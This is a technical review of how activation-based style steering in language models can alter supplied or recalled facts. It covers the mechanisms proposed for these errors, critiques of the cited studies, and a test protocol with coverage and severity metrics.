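# Semantic leakage in style-steered language models: when a change of style changes the facts

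## What style steering is and which facts it can change

Style steering is a way to make a large language model write in a chosen style, such as formal, sympathetic or Shakespearean, by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it generates text. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. People use it to change the wording and keep the content, but a steered reply sometimes leaves out a name, garbles a number, or wrongly answers a question that the same model answers correctly without steering. Some researchers call these changes in content semantic leakage.

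*Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, 2026) uses the customer-support message "Alex, order ORD-1234 delayed" as an example. The company wants to be able to answer it in an empathetic or a formal tone. An empathetic reply might begin by apologizing to Alex for the wait, and a formal one might begin by acknowledging the delay to order ORD-1234. Both replies must preserve the customer's name, the order number and the product, a pair of wireless headphones. The quoted message doesn't mention the headphones, but in a real support system such a detail can come from a record that accompanies the message. The order number leaves the least room for error, because a reply about ORD-1243 would concern someone else's order.

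### The recipe

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "ORD-1234" might split into "ORD", "-", "123" and "4". For each token, the model computes a vector of numbers, called the token's activation, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Part of what each layer adds comes from attention heads, parallel units that move information from one token position to another. When the reply reaches the place where the order number belongs, attention heads can bring the number over from the customer's message. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

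Anything that someone adds to the residual stream at one layer therefore reaches all the layers above it. Style steering relies on this, and the basic recipe is short:

1. Collect a set of texts in the target style and a set of plain texts, ideally with the same content.
2. Run every text through the model and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations of the styled texts, average those of the plain texts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the style vector, v.
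4. While the model generates a reply, take the activation h at the chosen layer and replace it with h′ = h + αv.

α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual, and larger values push the text further toward the style. The simplest version adds the same vector αv at every token position, whether the token is "sorry" or a piece of an order number. This takes one extra vector addition per token, which is negligible compared with the rest of the model's computation.

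*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) introduced style vectors of this kind for large models. Turner and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the difference between a model's activations on two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate", could steer how it completed a sentence. Konen and colleagues replaced the single pair with collections of labelled text: 542,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, positive or negative; about 5,000 Reddit comments, each expressing one of six basic emotions; and 18,395 sentences of Shakespeare with modern translations. Their method differs slightly from step 3 above because they subtract the average of all the other styles in the collection. The vector for joy, for example, is joy minus the average of the other five emotions, with no neutral text. Only the Shakespeare collection contrasts a style with plain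 prose of the same content.

Their model was Alpaca-7B, in which every activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. They added the vectors at layers 18, 19 and 20 of 33, because a simple classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones almost perfectly from the activations there. They also tried a slower method, based on Subramani and colleagues (2022). An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model reproduce one particular sentence from an empty prompt, and the style vector is the difference between averages of many such vectors. The search took about 150 hours of computing on the Yelp reviews and left 470 usable vectors per layer. Recording activations took at most eight hours for an entire dataset and gave a stronger steering effect on the reviews, so later work adopted that method.

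The subtraction keeps whatever differs, on average, between the two sets of texts. Only the choice of texts restricts that difference to style, and it does so imperfectly. For example, Konen and colleagues asked the model what a day in a typical family looked like in 1980 and steered it toward positive Yelp reviews. The answer described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a great variety of dinners. They attribute the focus on food to the source of the vector, since people who write restaurant reviews write about food.

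A value of α means little outside the study that reports it. Konen and colleagues, who call it λ, used 0.8 for modern English and 1.6 for Shakespearean, but a sadness vector at strength 1 could already make the model do nothing but repeat the word "sadly". In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up from the same group at the German Aerospace Center, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues steered every layer of a Llama-3 model at once, and the text often became incoherent above 0.35. Shrivastava and colleagues first scale their vector to length one, which changes the meaning of α again.

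Diallo and colleagues also state an assumption that most of this work leaves implicit, that style is how something is said rather than what is said. They compare style to a filter over the same content, under which "the facts stay the same". This is a reasonable definition of style, but their experiment did not test the empirical claim that the added vector leaves the facts unchanged. They had 190 people read texts at eight steering strengths and rate each for six emotions and for comprehensibility. Nobody was asked to check whether the statements in the texts were still true, and the comprehensibility ratings could miss factual errors because a reply with the wrong order number can still be easy to understand.

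### What counts as a changed fact

In this report, a fact is a piece of content that somebody can check: a name, a number, a date, an identifier, a product, or a statement about the world that is true or false. Much of what a model writes contains no facts in this sense. When Konen and colleagues asked their model for a personal anecdote about a vacation, positive steering produced a happy family trip to the beach, and negative steering produced a story of racist abuse and physical assault. The two stories had almost nothing in common, yet no fact changed, because the model had never taken a vacation that either story could misreport. If the prompt had contained notes on a real trip, the same differences would have meant serious factual errors.

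The boundary is less clear in customer support. Shrivastava and colleagues extract six types of item from each message: the customer's name, the order number, the product, the problem, the urgency and the sentiment. The first four are facts in the sense above. Urgency is a fact if the customer stated a deadline, and otherwise an impression. If the customer sounds angry, a good reply should take that into account, but an empathetic reply loses nothing by leaving out the word "angry".

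A fact counts as *changed* only if its value is different and the steering caused the difference. The wording may vary. For example, "4 March" and "March 4th" are the same date, and a formal letter may turn "headphones didn't come" into a sentence about non-delivery without altering what happened. Models also drop and distort facts without steering, so the natural comparison is the same model's answer to the same prompt at α = 0. If that unsteered answer also gets the order number wrong, the style vector did not cause the error.

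### Supplied facts and recalled facts

Alex's order number is a supplied fact because the prompt gives it, and the output should preserve it. A recalled fact is one the model has to produce from its training, such as the answer to "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" That question is among the fifty factual prompts on which Konen and colleagues found that steering made little difference to the tone of the output.

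The two kinds of fact fail differently. The prompt contains the exact value of a supplied fact, and the model has to copy it to the right place. The model can't have learned Alex's order number in training, so if it copies the number wrongly, it has no other way to recover it. The error is usually a missing or altered string, which anyone who has the prompt can find by comparing it with the output. Software can make this comparison. It can also remove the number before generation and put it back afterwards, as Shrivastava and colleagues' system does.

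When a model recalls a fact, there is no answer written in advance to compare its output with or to protect from changes. The model has to reconstruct the fact from its weights, and when that goes wrong, it usually produces a fluent but false sentence. Finding the error takes an outside source. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "Which birds can add up numbers just as well as humans?" A correct answer in any style has to reject the question's false premise. According to the paper, the model steered toward Shakespearean English instead affirmed that fowls can add up numbers as well as man.

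The example is less convincing than its place at the start of Shen and colleagues' paper suggests. The steered sentence opens "N neth erst been documented", which is not English of any period. A generous reader could take the garbled first words for a negation, which would make the answer true. Shen and colleagues have other evidence for the phenomenon, but this example shows that judging a recalled fact in heavily stylised text can be much harder than checking whether a reply contains "ORD-1234".

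A single reply can depend on both supplied and recalled facts. If Alex also asks whether the headphones survive rain, the model needs the product's name, which the prompt supplies, and a specification, which the model must recall unless the prompt includes a data sheet. A remedy that guarantees supplied facts are reproduced correctly may not make recalled facts any more accurate.

### Four kinds of error

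Suppose the support system adds a line to the prompt saying that a storm has delayed 1,487 orders, including Alex's. A steered reply can then go wrong in four ways.

*Substitution* replaces the right value with a wrong one. ORD-1234 becomes ORD-1243, Alex becomes Alice, or the headphones become earbuds. When the model is recalling a fact, it might name the wrong painter. Substitutions are hard for readers to notice because they leave no gap, and a wrong order number looks as trustworthy as the right one.

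*Omission* leaves the value out. The sentence "We are so very sorry about your order, and we know how frustrating this is" doesn't identify the order. A model can also omit a fact it has to recall, for example by writing a flowery tribute to rivers in general instead of naming the world's longest. Whether an omission matters depends on the task. A reply that addresses Alex as "you" throughout has arguably lost nothing, unless the instructions required the name.

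*Invention* adds a checkable claim that has no basis in the prompt or in the world, such as that the parcel will arrive on Thursday or that the company has refunded the shipping fee. An empathetic style makes this more likely, because consoling people often involves promising them something. Checking whether the supplied values are still present will not detect an invention, because a response can keep all of them and still add an unsupported claim.

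*Blurring* keeps the value but makes it less exact. "1,487 orders" becomes "about 1,500 orders", "4 March" becomes "early March", and "wireless headphones" becomes "your device". Of the four errors, only blurring is something a style can legitimately call for, since people round numbers in casual speech and an exact count of the orders held up by the storm would sound odd in a chatty reply. Rounding is harmless when the statement is still true, as the word "about" ensures here, and the reader has no use for the exact digits. Alex does not need to know whether the storm held up 1,487 orders or 1,500. But readers need the exact figure for an amount owed, a dose of medicine or a deadline, however relaxed the style. Identifiers cannot be blurred at all, because an order number "around 1,200" does not identify any order. Since whether rounding is acceptable depends on the task, someone has to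 decide beforehand which values may be rounded. Otherwise an evaluator will either mark the model down for following the style or excuse it for losing a figure that mattered.

### The name "semantic leakage"

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) coined the term "semantic leakage" in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, before it was applied to style steering. They used it for a different phenomenon, in which irrelevant words in a prompt influence the output. Given the prompt "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". In another example, the output said that a man who likes yellow works as a school bus driver. They defined semantic leakage as an undue influence of the meaning of words in the prompt, which makes the output more closely related to those words than one would expect in natural text. To measure it, they compared each answer with the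 answer to a control prompt that left out the concept being tested, such as koalas, and counted how often the first answer was closer in meaning to that concept. Without leakage, this should happen half the time. Across 109 prompts and 13 models, it happened between 61 and 86 percent of the time, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. They also noted a related effect in image generation, where a request for a zebra and a street produces a zebra crossing.

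Research on leakage in this sense continues. Smilga studied it in smaller models in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025), and *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) extends it to information that a model is told to hide but that still affects the theme of what it writes. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) asked whether models leak only because they are inferring what one person is like from limited evidence. They gave nine models prompts in which Henry likes koalas and the question is about Michael's favourite food. The word's presence was enough to make all nine leak above the chance rate, and four leaked more than when the koalas and the question were both about the same man.

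No one in this line of work adds anything to the activations, and the answers need not contradict any fact in the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues use "semantic leakage" differently, for cases where a steering vector interferes with the entities in a message, so that the model paraphrases or replaces them, or where marks of the style spill over onto them. They cite Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, for the term, but it appears nowhere in that paper or its appendices, and the paper is not about steering vectors. Sheng and colleagues searched for strings of odd words that, when placed before a prompt, make GPT-2 describe a demographic group more or less favourably. They come closest to the idea when they remark that these strings have "strong topical influences" on the output. For example, a string containing "Ministers UNESCO" brings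 in vocabulary from international relations. If anything, this anticipates semantic leakage in Gonen and colleagues' sense, but Shrivastava and colleagues do not cite their paper. The steering sense therefore rests only on Shrivastava and colleagues' 2026 definition.

Shen and colleagues use a third term, "stylization-induced truthfulness collapse", for when steered models give false answers to general-knowledge questions. The term identifies the cause precisely, but it covers only recalled facts, and "collapse" presupposes a large effect.

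From here on, semantic leakage means a change in checkable content caused by an intervention that was meant to change only style. The definition covers supplied and recalled facts and all four kinds of error. It is wider than Shrivastava and colleagues' definition because it counts omissions and inventions, but narrower in that a stylistic flourish on or around a name counts only if the name itself changes. It does not cover Gonen's koala example.

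## Why a push toward a style can change a fact

The update h′ = h + αv applies to an order number as it does to any other text, but that alone doesn't explain why the number comes out wrong. Every layer of a transformer adds vectors to the residual stream, and the model normally still keeps track of the customer's message. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms. The style vector may contain content as well as style. Style and truth may share attention heads. The push also falls on the tokens where the model is copying a value. Finally, a strong push may move activations outside the range that later layers can handle. Researchers have measured parts of each mechanism, but seldom with style vectors, and almost never with a changed name or number as the outcome. A rival explanation is that the style changes which speaker the model is portraying, and some speakers get facts wrong, so the error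 isn't a malfunction.

### The vector contains content

When the styled and plain texts come in pairs with the same content, subtracting one from the other should remove the content. Pairs seldom match that well. An empathetic rewrite of a complaint tends to run longer, mention feelings and leave out a detail or two. The difference between the activations of pair i is therefore

d_i = s + c_i

where s is the style, which every pair shares, and c_i is the content in which the two texts of pair i differ. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, use this kind of decomposition and call the problem content pollution. They argue that plain subtraction isolates the style only if the paired texts agree extremely closely in content. Averaging n pairs gives

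v = s + (c_1 + … + c_n) / n

If the content differences are random, they point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, and the length of their average shrinks as 1/√n. Suppose that s has length 1 and each c_i has length 3, so that a single pair contains three times as much content as style. In a space of thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to s, and Pythagoras' theorem then gives the cosine between v and pure style (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular):

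cos(v, s) = 1 / √(1 + 9/n)

With one pair the cosine is 0.32, with 10 pairs about 0.73, and with 100 pairs about 0.96.

A vector with a cosine of 0.96 to the style direction still has leftover content of length 0.3, and steering multiplies the whole vector. At α = 10, steering adds 10 units of style and 3 units of content, which is as much content as separated the two texts of a single pair. Reducing the leftover content by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many pairs.

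More pairs don't remove a topic difference that all the pairs share, because averaging keeps whatever they have in common. If every pair includes the same topic difference b, of length 1 and perpendicular to s, on top of the random content, the average approaches s + b. Its cosine with pure style then never rises above 0.71, however many pairs there are.

When Konen and colleagues steered with Yelp reviews, breakfasts and dinners appeared in the output. This looks like a case of b, but it is slightly puzzling because the positive and negative sets were both reviews, so the food content should have cancelled. Perhaps positive reviews talk more about the food and negative ones more about the wait and the bill, so that subtracting one set from the other would leave some food content.

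*Style or Content?* (2026) calculates how much a text's content can reveal about its style to a classifier when content differs systematically between styles. Suppose that some of the content appears in every style and the rest in only one. Shared content reveals nothing about the style and unshared content identifies it completely, so content alone removes a fraction of the uncertainty about style equal to one minus the shared fraction. If two styles share half of their content, a classifier that ignores style can still remove half of the uncertainty. The paper doesn't study steering vectors, but a vector computed as a difference of averages has the same ambiguity between style and content, because it is also derived only from the two sets of texts.

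How large b and c_i are in real style vectors is still a guess. Wang and colleagues assume the content noise exists and design a method to filter it out, but they don't measure it separately. Shrivastava and colleagues assert that names and order numbers would stay in the vector as "factual noise", so they write their contrast texts with placeholders instead of real values. Their main comparison can't test this assertion because the full system and the steering-only baseline use the same vector. A test would need to compare two vectors on the same customer messages, one made from texts with placeholders and one from the same texts with the real values.

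Content in the vector would also explain some errors much better than others. Food content left in the vector pushes a text toward food and can produce an invented breakfast. Leftover content is a poor explanation for ORD-1234 turning into ORD-1243, because the order numbers in the contrast texts vary from pair to pair. Averaging removes them as random variation, and nothing in the average would favour a 4 before a 3.

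### Style and truth share attention heads

Even a vector that encodes only style could change the facts in an answer if the model also uses the same directions for something else. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the published version of the preprint that has the example of birds adding up numbers. It looked for such an overlap one attention head at a time.

They computed two directions in each head's output space. The style direction is the average output on stylised answers minus the average on ordinary answers. The truth direction is the average on truthful answers minus the average on untruthful ones. They also trained two simple classifiers on each head, one to tell stylised answers from ordinary ones and the other to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones. They called a head a Relevant Head if it ranked near the top on both tasks. Then they measured the absolute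 value of the cosine between the two directions.

When the style and truth directions came from different heads, their cosine was close to zero. This serves as a baseline, since unrelated directions in a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. When both directions came from the same head, the cosine was larger in Relevant Heads than in the others, where it wasn't significantly above the baseline. So on this measure, style and truth overlap mainly in the heads that are sensitive to both.

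The preprint by Shen and colleagues compared Relevant Heads with the rest and reported t = 2.7052, p = 0.0011 and an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations) of −0.717. These figures can't all be right, because a t of 2.7052 can't produce a two-sided p below about 0.007, however many heads are tested. The conference version gives t = 2.71, p = 0.01 and d = 0.64, which are consistent with one another but are weaker evidence than the preprint reported. If the two groups varied about equally, these values imply that the smaller group held no more than about 36 heads. The overlap probably exists, but the evidence for it comes from a modest sample.

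Shen and colleagues call the overlap "a primary cause" of false answers in stylised text. Their cosines don't establish that, because they omit the sign, which determines whether a style push moves the output toward truthful or untruthful answers. Suppose that steering moves a head's output by 10 units along the style direction. If the cosine between the style and truth directions is −0.1, the output moves one unit toward untruthful answers, and if it is +0.1, the output moves one unit toward truthful ones. Without the sign, both heads would count as equally entangled, even though the style push should make the model slightly more accurate in the second case.

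Two other findings are consistent with their account but don't settle it. When they projected the activations of stylised and ordinary answers onto a head's truth-related directions, the two groups fell in different places, so changing the style moves activations along those directions. They also found that the heads that best separated true from false answers were mostly in the middle layers, while style-sensitive heads were spread over all layers. Steering is often applied in the middle layers, so it often acts where most of the heads that separate true from false answers are.

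So the overlap has been measured, but its role in producing false answers is mostly inferred. A more direct test is to remove the overlap and count the false answers again. The remedy that Shen and colleagues propose comes close to this test because it separates the two directions. In any case, the mechanism covers only recalled facts. They built the truth direction from true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and nothing suggests that a head uses the same direction when it copies Alex's order number out of a message.

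### The push reaches tokens that copy a value

Copying a supplied fact can fail in a simpler way, because some other token outscores the right one. The model ranks the candidate tokens by a score, or logit, which it computes by multiplying the final vector by a matrix W. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which steering acts directly on that final vector, so that the scores are

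W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

Every score then changes in a straight line as α grows, and so does the gap between any two tokens.

A reply might begin "We are so very sorry about your order". The correct next token is "ORD", which starts the order number, and its closest rival is "and", which would lead to a remark about how frustrating the wait must be. Suppose that "ORD" leads by 1.5 without steering, and that each unit of α reduces that lead by 0.25 because the empathetic vector raises the score of "and" relative to "ORD". The lead is then 1.5 − 0.25α. It reaches zero at α = 6, and any stronger push makes the model leave out the order number.

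As α rises to 6, the effect on the output depends on how the model picks tokens. If it always picks the token with the highest score, nothing changes until the margin is gone, and then the number disappears. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, and only these two tokens are possible, "ORD" has an 82 percent chance at α = 0, 68 percent at α = 3 and 50 percent at α = 6. Someone who tests a strength of 3 on a few messages could easily miss the loss.

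The 0.25 matters as much as the 1.5. It measures how much more the vector favours the rival than the right token, so it depends on the rival. There is good reason to expect a vector for empathetic text to favour "and" at this point, but no obvious reason to expect it to favour "3" over "4" in the middle of an order number. On this reasoning, a fairly clean style vector should make a model omit identifiers more often than get them wrong. None of the work discussed here has tested this.

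Long identifiers are still fragile, because every token has to be right. If the model copies each token correctly 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it copies an eight-token identifier correctly with probability 0.99⁸, or 92 percent. In a race between two tokens, 99 percent corresponds to a logit margin of about 4.6. If each unit of α lowers that margin by 0.25, then at α = 4 the margin is 3.6, the chance per token is 97.3 percent and the chance for the whole identifier is 81 percent. The share of wrong identifiers rises from 8 to 19 percent, although accuracy per token falls by less than two points.

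Other settings can reduce the same margin. Shrivastava and colleagues generated all their replies with a repetition penalty of 1.3, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Many implementations also penalize tokens that appear in the prompt. If theirs did, the penalty made the model less likely to copy the values that the reply needed, with or without a style vector.

In a real transformer the scores don't follow straight lines, because the layers above the steered one respond to the push and rescale it. The example is therefore best treated as an approximation for small changes in α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their broader predictions on eleven models, with vectors for twelve concepts such as joy, depression and evil. As α increased, the probability of a typical word related to the concept rose to a peak and then fell, and at very high strengths a few tokens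 took most of the probability. In their simplified model, tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. By this prediction, the pieces of an order number in a customer support reply would already be losing probability while words of sympathy were still gaining it. But the researchers tracked words like "sadness" and "happiness", not identifiers.

There is good evidence that a push changes the relative probabilities of tokens, but the claim that this causes a model to lose an order number is conjecture. Shrivastava and colleagues include that claim in their definition of semantic leakage, yet their system pushes placeholders as hard as ordinary words, and they don't compare it with one that leaves placeholders unsteered. Switching the push off only while the model writes a supplied value would isolate the effect. Methods that steer fewer tokens or fewer heads are a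 partial step toward that test.

### A strong push takes activations outside their usual range

A strong push can also weaken the information about the order, which the margin example treats as intact but outweighed. Each layer begins by rescaling its input to a standard length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and steering adds a perpendicular push of length 10. The sum has length 14.1. When the next layer scales it back to 10, everything in the original activation is reduced to 71 percent of its former strength. A push of length 30 reduces it to 32 percent.

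Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if someone steers every position of a transformer and keeps raising α, the final scores approach values that depend only on the steering vector. In that limit, the output no longer depends on the prompt, so it can match a supplied fact only by chance. Konen and colleagues' model seems to have come close to this limit when a sadness vector made it repeat the word "sadly".

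Attention heads receive the same mixture. A head computes how much to attend to each earlier position and copies information from those positions through the value pathway. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) worked out how an added vector changes a head's output. When the same vector is added at every position, the head picks up the same extra term from each one. Its output is the usual information, rescaled, plus a term that depends on the input only through a scaling factor. A head that fetches "1234" from Alex's message therefore still fetches it, but more weakly and with this term added.

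This algebra holds for any vector added at every position, including a style vector. The paper's experiments concern refusal, meaning whether a model declines a request. Cheng and colleagues steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters but kept their attention scores at the unsteered values, so the heads attended to the same positions as they would without steering. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 percent on average. Freezing the content the heads carried reduced it by 64 percent, and removing only the fixed extra term reduced it by 47 percent. The vectors worked mostly by changing the content the heads carried and hardly at all by changing where they attended.

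If style vectors behave in the same way, a steered model still attends to the right order number but does not use it reliably. The percentages may not apply to style vectors, and Cheng and colleagues warn that some of their findings could be specific to refusal. There is also reason to expect a difference, because refusing a request requires no exact copying. A small shift of attention from the order number to the 1,487 delayed orders mentioned elsewhere in the prompt would not affect a refusal but could put the wrong number in the reply to Alex.

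The size of the disturbance also varies from token to token at the same α. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates two effects of adding a vector to an activation, the change in its direction and the change in its length (norm). A perpendicular push of length 10 turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but turns an activation of length 20 by only 27 degrees. A strength that is moderate on average may therefore be severe for some tokens, which could include digits or names.

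The paper tests the two effects separately on seven models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only an activation's direction recognised these concepts about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. Length still affected how well the model worked. Two methods turned the activations to exactly the same direction, but one then restored their original length and the other let it change. At high strengths, restoring the length made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text and lowered its score on 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Making the activations 20 percent longer improved text prediction by a factor of about 1.8 at the strongest setting and hardly altered the effect on the target concept.

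The paper's explanation is that a strong push leaves less room in the activation for other information. At the strongest setting, the cosine between the activation and the concept direction is 0.7, which leaves 71 percent of the activation's length for everything else. Lengthening the activation by a fifth raises this to 86 percent of the original length. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but the measured drop on MMLU, which tests recalled facts, is probably the best evidence that a strong push damages factual recall whatever concept the vector represents. None of the vectors was for a style like formality or Shakespearean English, although sentiment comes close, and no task required the model to reproduce a name or a number.

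Other papers from 2026 describe the usual range as a manifold, a curved surface near which the activations of ordinary text lie. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt would produce. The proof doesn't require a large push, so the result should apply equally to a push too weak to change a single word. The effect on facts depends on how far outside the range an activation lies and how the later layers respond, and the theorem doesn't cover either. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that an activation becomes less usable as it moves away from the manifold, and bases its model of steering on that assumption. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes existing methods as prone to producing corrupted activations, but the harm it describes is less fluent text.

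An experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) bears more directly on facts because it uses questions with checkable answers, such as "What is four days after Monday?" It moves the model's activations from one answer toward another. Moving them in a straight line, as style steering does, gave probabilities over the answers that were far from any the model produces without steering. Moving them along a curve fitted through the model's ordinary activations kept the probabilities close to normal. The experiment was meant to change the answer, whereas style steering is meant to preserve it, so the result shows only that straight-line pushes can disturb how a model answers such questions.

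Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for their simplified model that cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rises with the square of the steering strength α near zero. Doubling a small α therefore makes the increase about four times as large. In tests of real models on a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy followed the predicted U-shape around zero and levelled off at high strengths. They conclude that steering always harms overall performance. This is less worrying for style vectors, because a model steered toward Shakespearean English should predict modern web pages less well even if it gets every fact right, and cross-entropy can't distinguish that from a loss of knowledge.

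### The model may be portraying a different speaker

A false answer could also be a competent imitation, although all four mechanisms treat it as a malfunction. A language model learns from text by people who differ in what they know and believe as well as in how they write, so a push toward one person's style may also bring in that person's beliefs. The conference version of the birds example fits this reading. After the garbled opening, the output of Shen and colleagues' steered model lists three kinds of bird, including parrots, as having some talent for arithmetic, which makes the answer much harder to read as a denial. A fanciful or credulous speaker from an earlier century might say the same thing, and the model might well answer correctly when imitating someone else.

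Nothing in the method for making a style vector prevents this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used the same difference of averages to make vectors for evil, lying and sycophancy, which are traits of a speaker more than ways of wording a message. If the only Shakespearean texts in a collection come from characters in plays, the difference between them and plain text includes being a character in a play. This would be part of b, the systematic difference in the earlier notation, but it deserves separate treatment because it would cause different errors. A leftover topic pulls every answer toward that topic, while a speaker's opinions can change answers on any topic, including ones absent from the contrast texts.

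None of the studies discussed here tests this explanation, but an experiment could separate it from the others. The experimenter would apply the same vector to the same heads at the same strength α, and add a sentence to the prompt that makes the speaker a careful modern naturalist who writes in Shakespeare's English. If the number of false answers falls while readers find the text just as Shakespearean, portrayal accounts for at least part of the problem. The experimenter would also have to test the added sentence at α = 0, in case it makes answers more accurate even without steering.

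Two comparisons would help show what causes the false answers. The first is to ask for Shakespearean English in the prompt without adding a vector. If the model gives the same false answers to the same questions, the vector can't be what produces them. The second is to add a random vector of the same length as the style vector, which takes activations out of their usual range without suggesting any speaker. If this makes as many answers false, the errors come mostly from the size of the push rather than the style.

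Facts supplied in the prompt can also help test whether an error comes from the model portraying a character, since a clerk in a play would still read the order number correctly. If steering loses the digits of ORD-1234, portrayal is an unlikely reason. If the digits survive but the answer describes birds doing arithmetic, portrayal is a likely reason. A weaker or cleaner steering vector might then restore the truth only by removing some of the character that the user asked for.

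## How to measure whether the facts survived

Two comparisons that would help separate these causes, asking for the style in the prompt and adding a random vector, also belong in any routine test for changed facts. Such a test has five steps:

1. For each test case, list the facts that a reply has to preserve.
2. Generate four replies: one unsteered, one that gets the style from an instruction in the prompt, one steered, and one steered with a random vector of the same length.
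3. Repeat the two steered versions at several strengths.
4. Compare every reply with the list, and look for claims that the source doesn't support.
5. Read a sample of the replies.

### Listing the facts

The tester should write the list before generating anything, because it is tempting to excuse an error after seeing it. For Alex's message, the list would contain the name Alex, the order number ORD-1234 and the product, Wireless headphones. Each entry should also include the forms that count as correct. The order number has only one correct form. For the product, the tester might accept "headphones" but not "device". For the 1,487 delayed orders, the tester might accept "about 1,500" or no figure.

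Invented cases are convenient because the tester knows the true values. Shrivastava and colleagues made their 600 support cases with two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one to play the customer and one to supply the support context. The names, order numbers and products came from separate pools for each case, so that a model couldn't get them right from memory. Real messages are messier, with misspelled names and two order numbers in one sentence, so a test on invented messages may understate the errors.

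For recalled facts, the list is a set of questions with verified answers. Shen and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, each with several true and several false answers. The tester should also keep the questions that the unsteered model gets wrong, because if only the ones it gets right remain, steering can lower the score but not raise it, and ordinary variation between two replies will look like damage.

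### Four replies to every case

The random vector needs the same length as the style vector v. To make one, draw a list g of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each dimension, and rescale it:

r = ‖v‖ · g / ‖g‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Then add αr at the same layer and the same tokens as αv. One draw could be unlucky, so it is better to use several. Everything else, including the repetition penalty, should stay the same in all four versions.

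Suppose that out of 100 replies of each kind, 2 unsteered, 4 prompted, 9 steered and 3 steered with a random vector contain a factual error. Steering then adds seven errors. Prompting for the style adds two, so about two of the seven probably come from the style itself and the other five from using a vector. The random vector adds only one, so the damage comes mostly from the steering vector's direction and only slightly from its size.

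This reasoning works only if the steered version gets its style from the vector alone. Shrivastava and colleagues' published algorithm builds the prompt from the message and the requested style, then also steers toward that style, so its output reflects both prompting and steering.

The prompted and steered replies should also be about equally strong in style, because a vector too weak to change the style will usually leave the facts unchanged too. Shen and colleagues explain the relatively high truthfulness of one method in their comparison this way. They measured style with a separately trained classifier, which can score any text however the model produced it. Shrivastava and colleagues use the cosine between the reply's activation and the style vector. That is a poor measure here because, if steering is on during the measurement, adding the vector directly raises the cosine, even if no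 reader would notice the style.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, come closest to this design. They had thirteen models summarise chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers, and compared summaries produced with prompting, steering, both or neither. They used eleven steering strengths from −5 to 5 and, unless otherwise noted, 250 articles per setting. Their vectors were for sentiment, toxicity, topic and readability. Readability is the closest of these to pure style. Adding a random vector and a list of facts would turn their experiment into the one described here.

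The steering strengths include zero, which allows an easy check on the code. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, steering at α = 0 must reproduce the unsteered reply word for word.

### Entity coverage and severity

Entity coverage is the share of listed values that appear verbatim in the reply:

coverage = (listed values found in the reply) / (listed values)

The Hallucination Severity Index, which Shrivastava and colleagues introduce, starts from the reply instead. It is the share of the reply's entities (names, numbers, products and the like) that are absent from the input:

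severity = (entities in the reply but not in the input) / max(entities in the reply, 1)

A faithful reply has high coverage and low severity. Suppose the source values are Alex, ORD-1234 and Wireless headphones, and the reply is "Dear Alex, order ORD-1243 for your headphones". Only Alex appears verbatim in the reply, so coverage is 1/3. Two of the reply's three entities, ORD-1243 and headphones, have no exact match in the input, so severity is 2/3. "Headphones" counts as heavily as the wrong order number in both scores, although only the order number could send Alex's complaint to the wrong file. If "headphones" is on the list as an accepted match, coverage rises to 2/3 and severity falls to 1/3.

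Severity is uninformative without coverage, because a reply that contains no entities gets the best possible severity score. For example, the reply "We are so very sorry" has a coverage of 0, but its severity is also 0, because the max in the formula turns 0/0 into 0/1. Shrivastava and colleagues interpret a severity of 0 as meaning that the input supports every entity in the response, which is trivially true when there are none. A model that steering has reduced to repeating "sadly" would get the same score.

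Severity also depends on the software that finds the entities. Shrivastava and colleagues use the small English model of spaCy, a language-processing library. Such models mainly detect people, organisations, places, dates and amounts, rather than ordinary nouns such as "headphones". If the software finds only Alex in the example reply, severity is 0 even though the order number is wrong. If it also finds ORD-1243, severity is 1/2. A pattern written for the company's order numbers finds them more reliably than a general-purpose model does.

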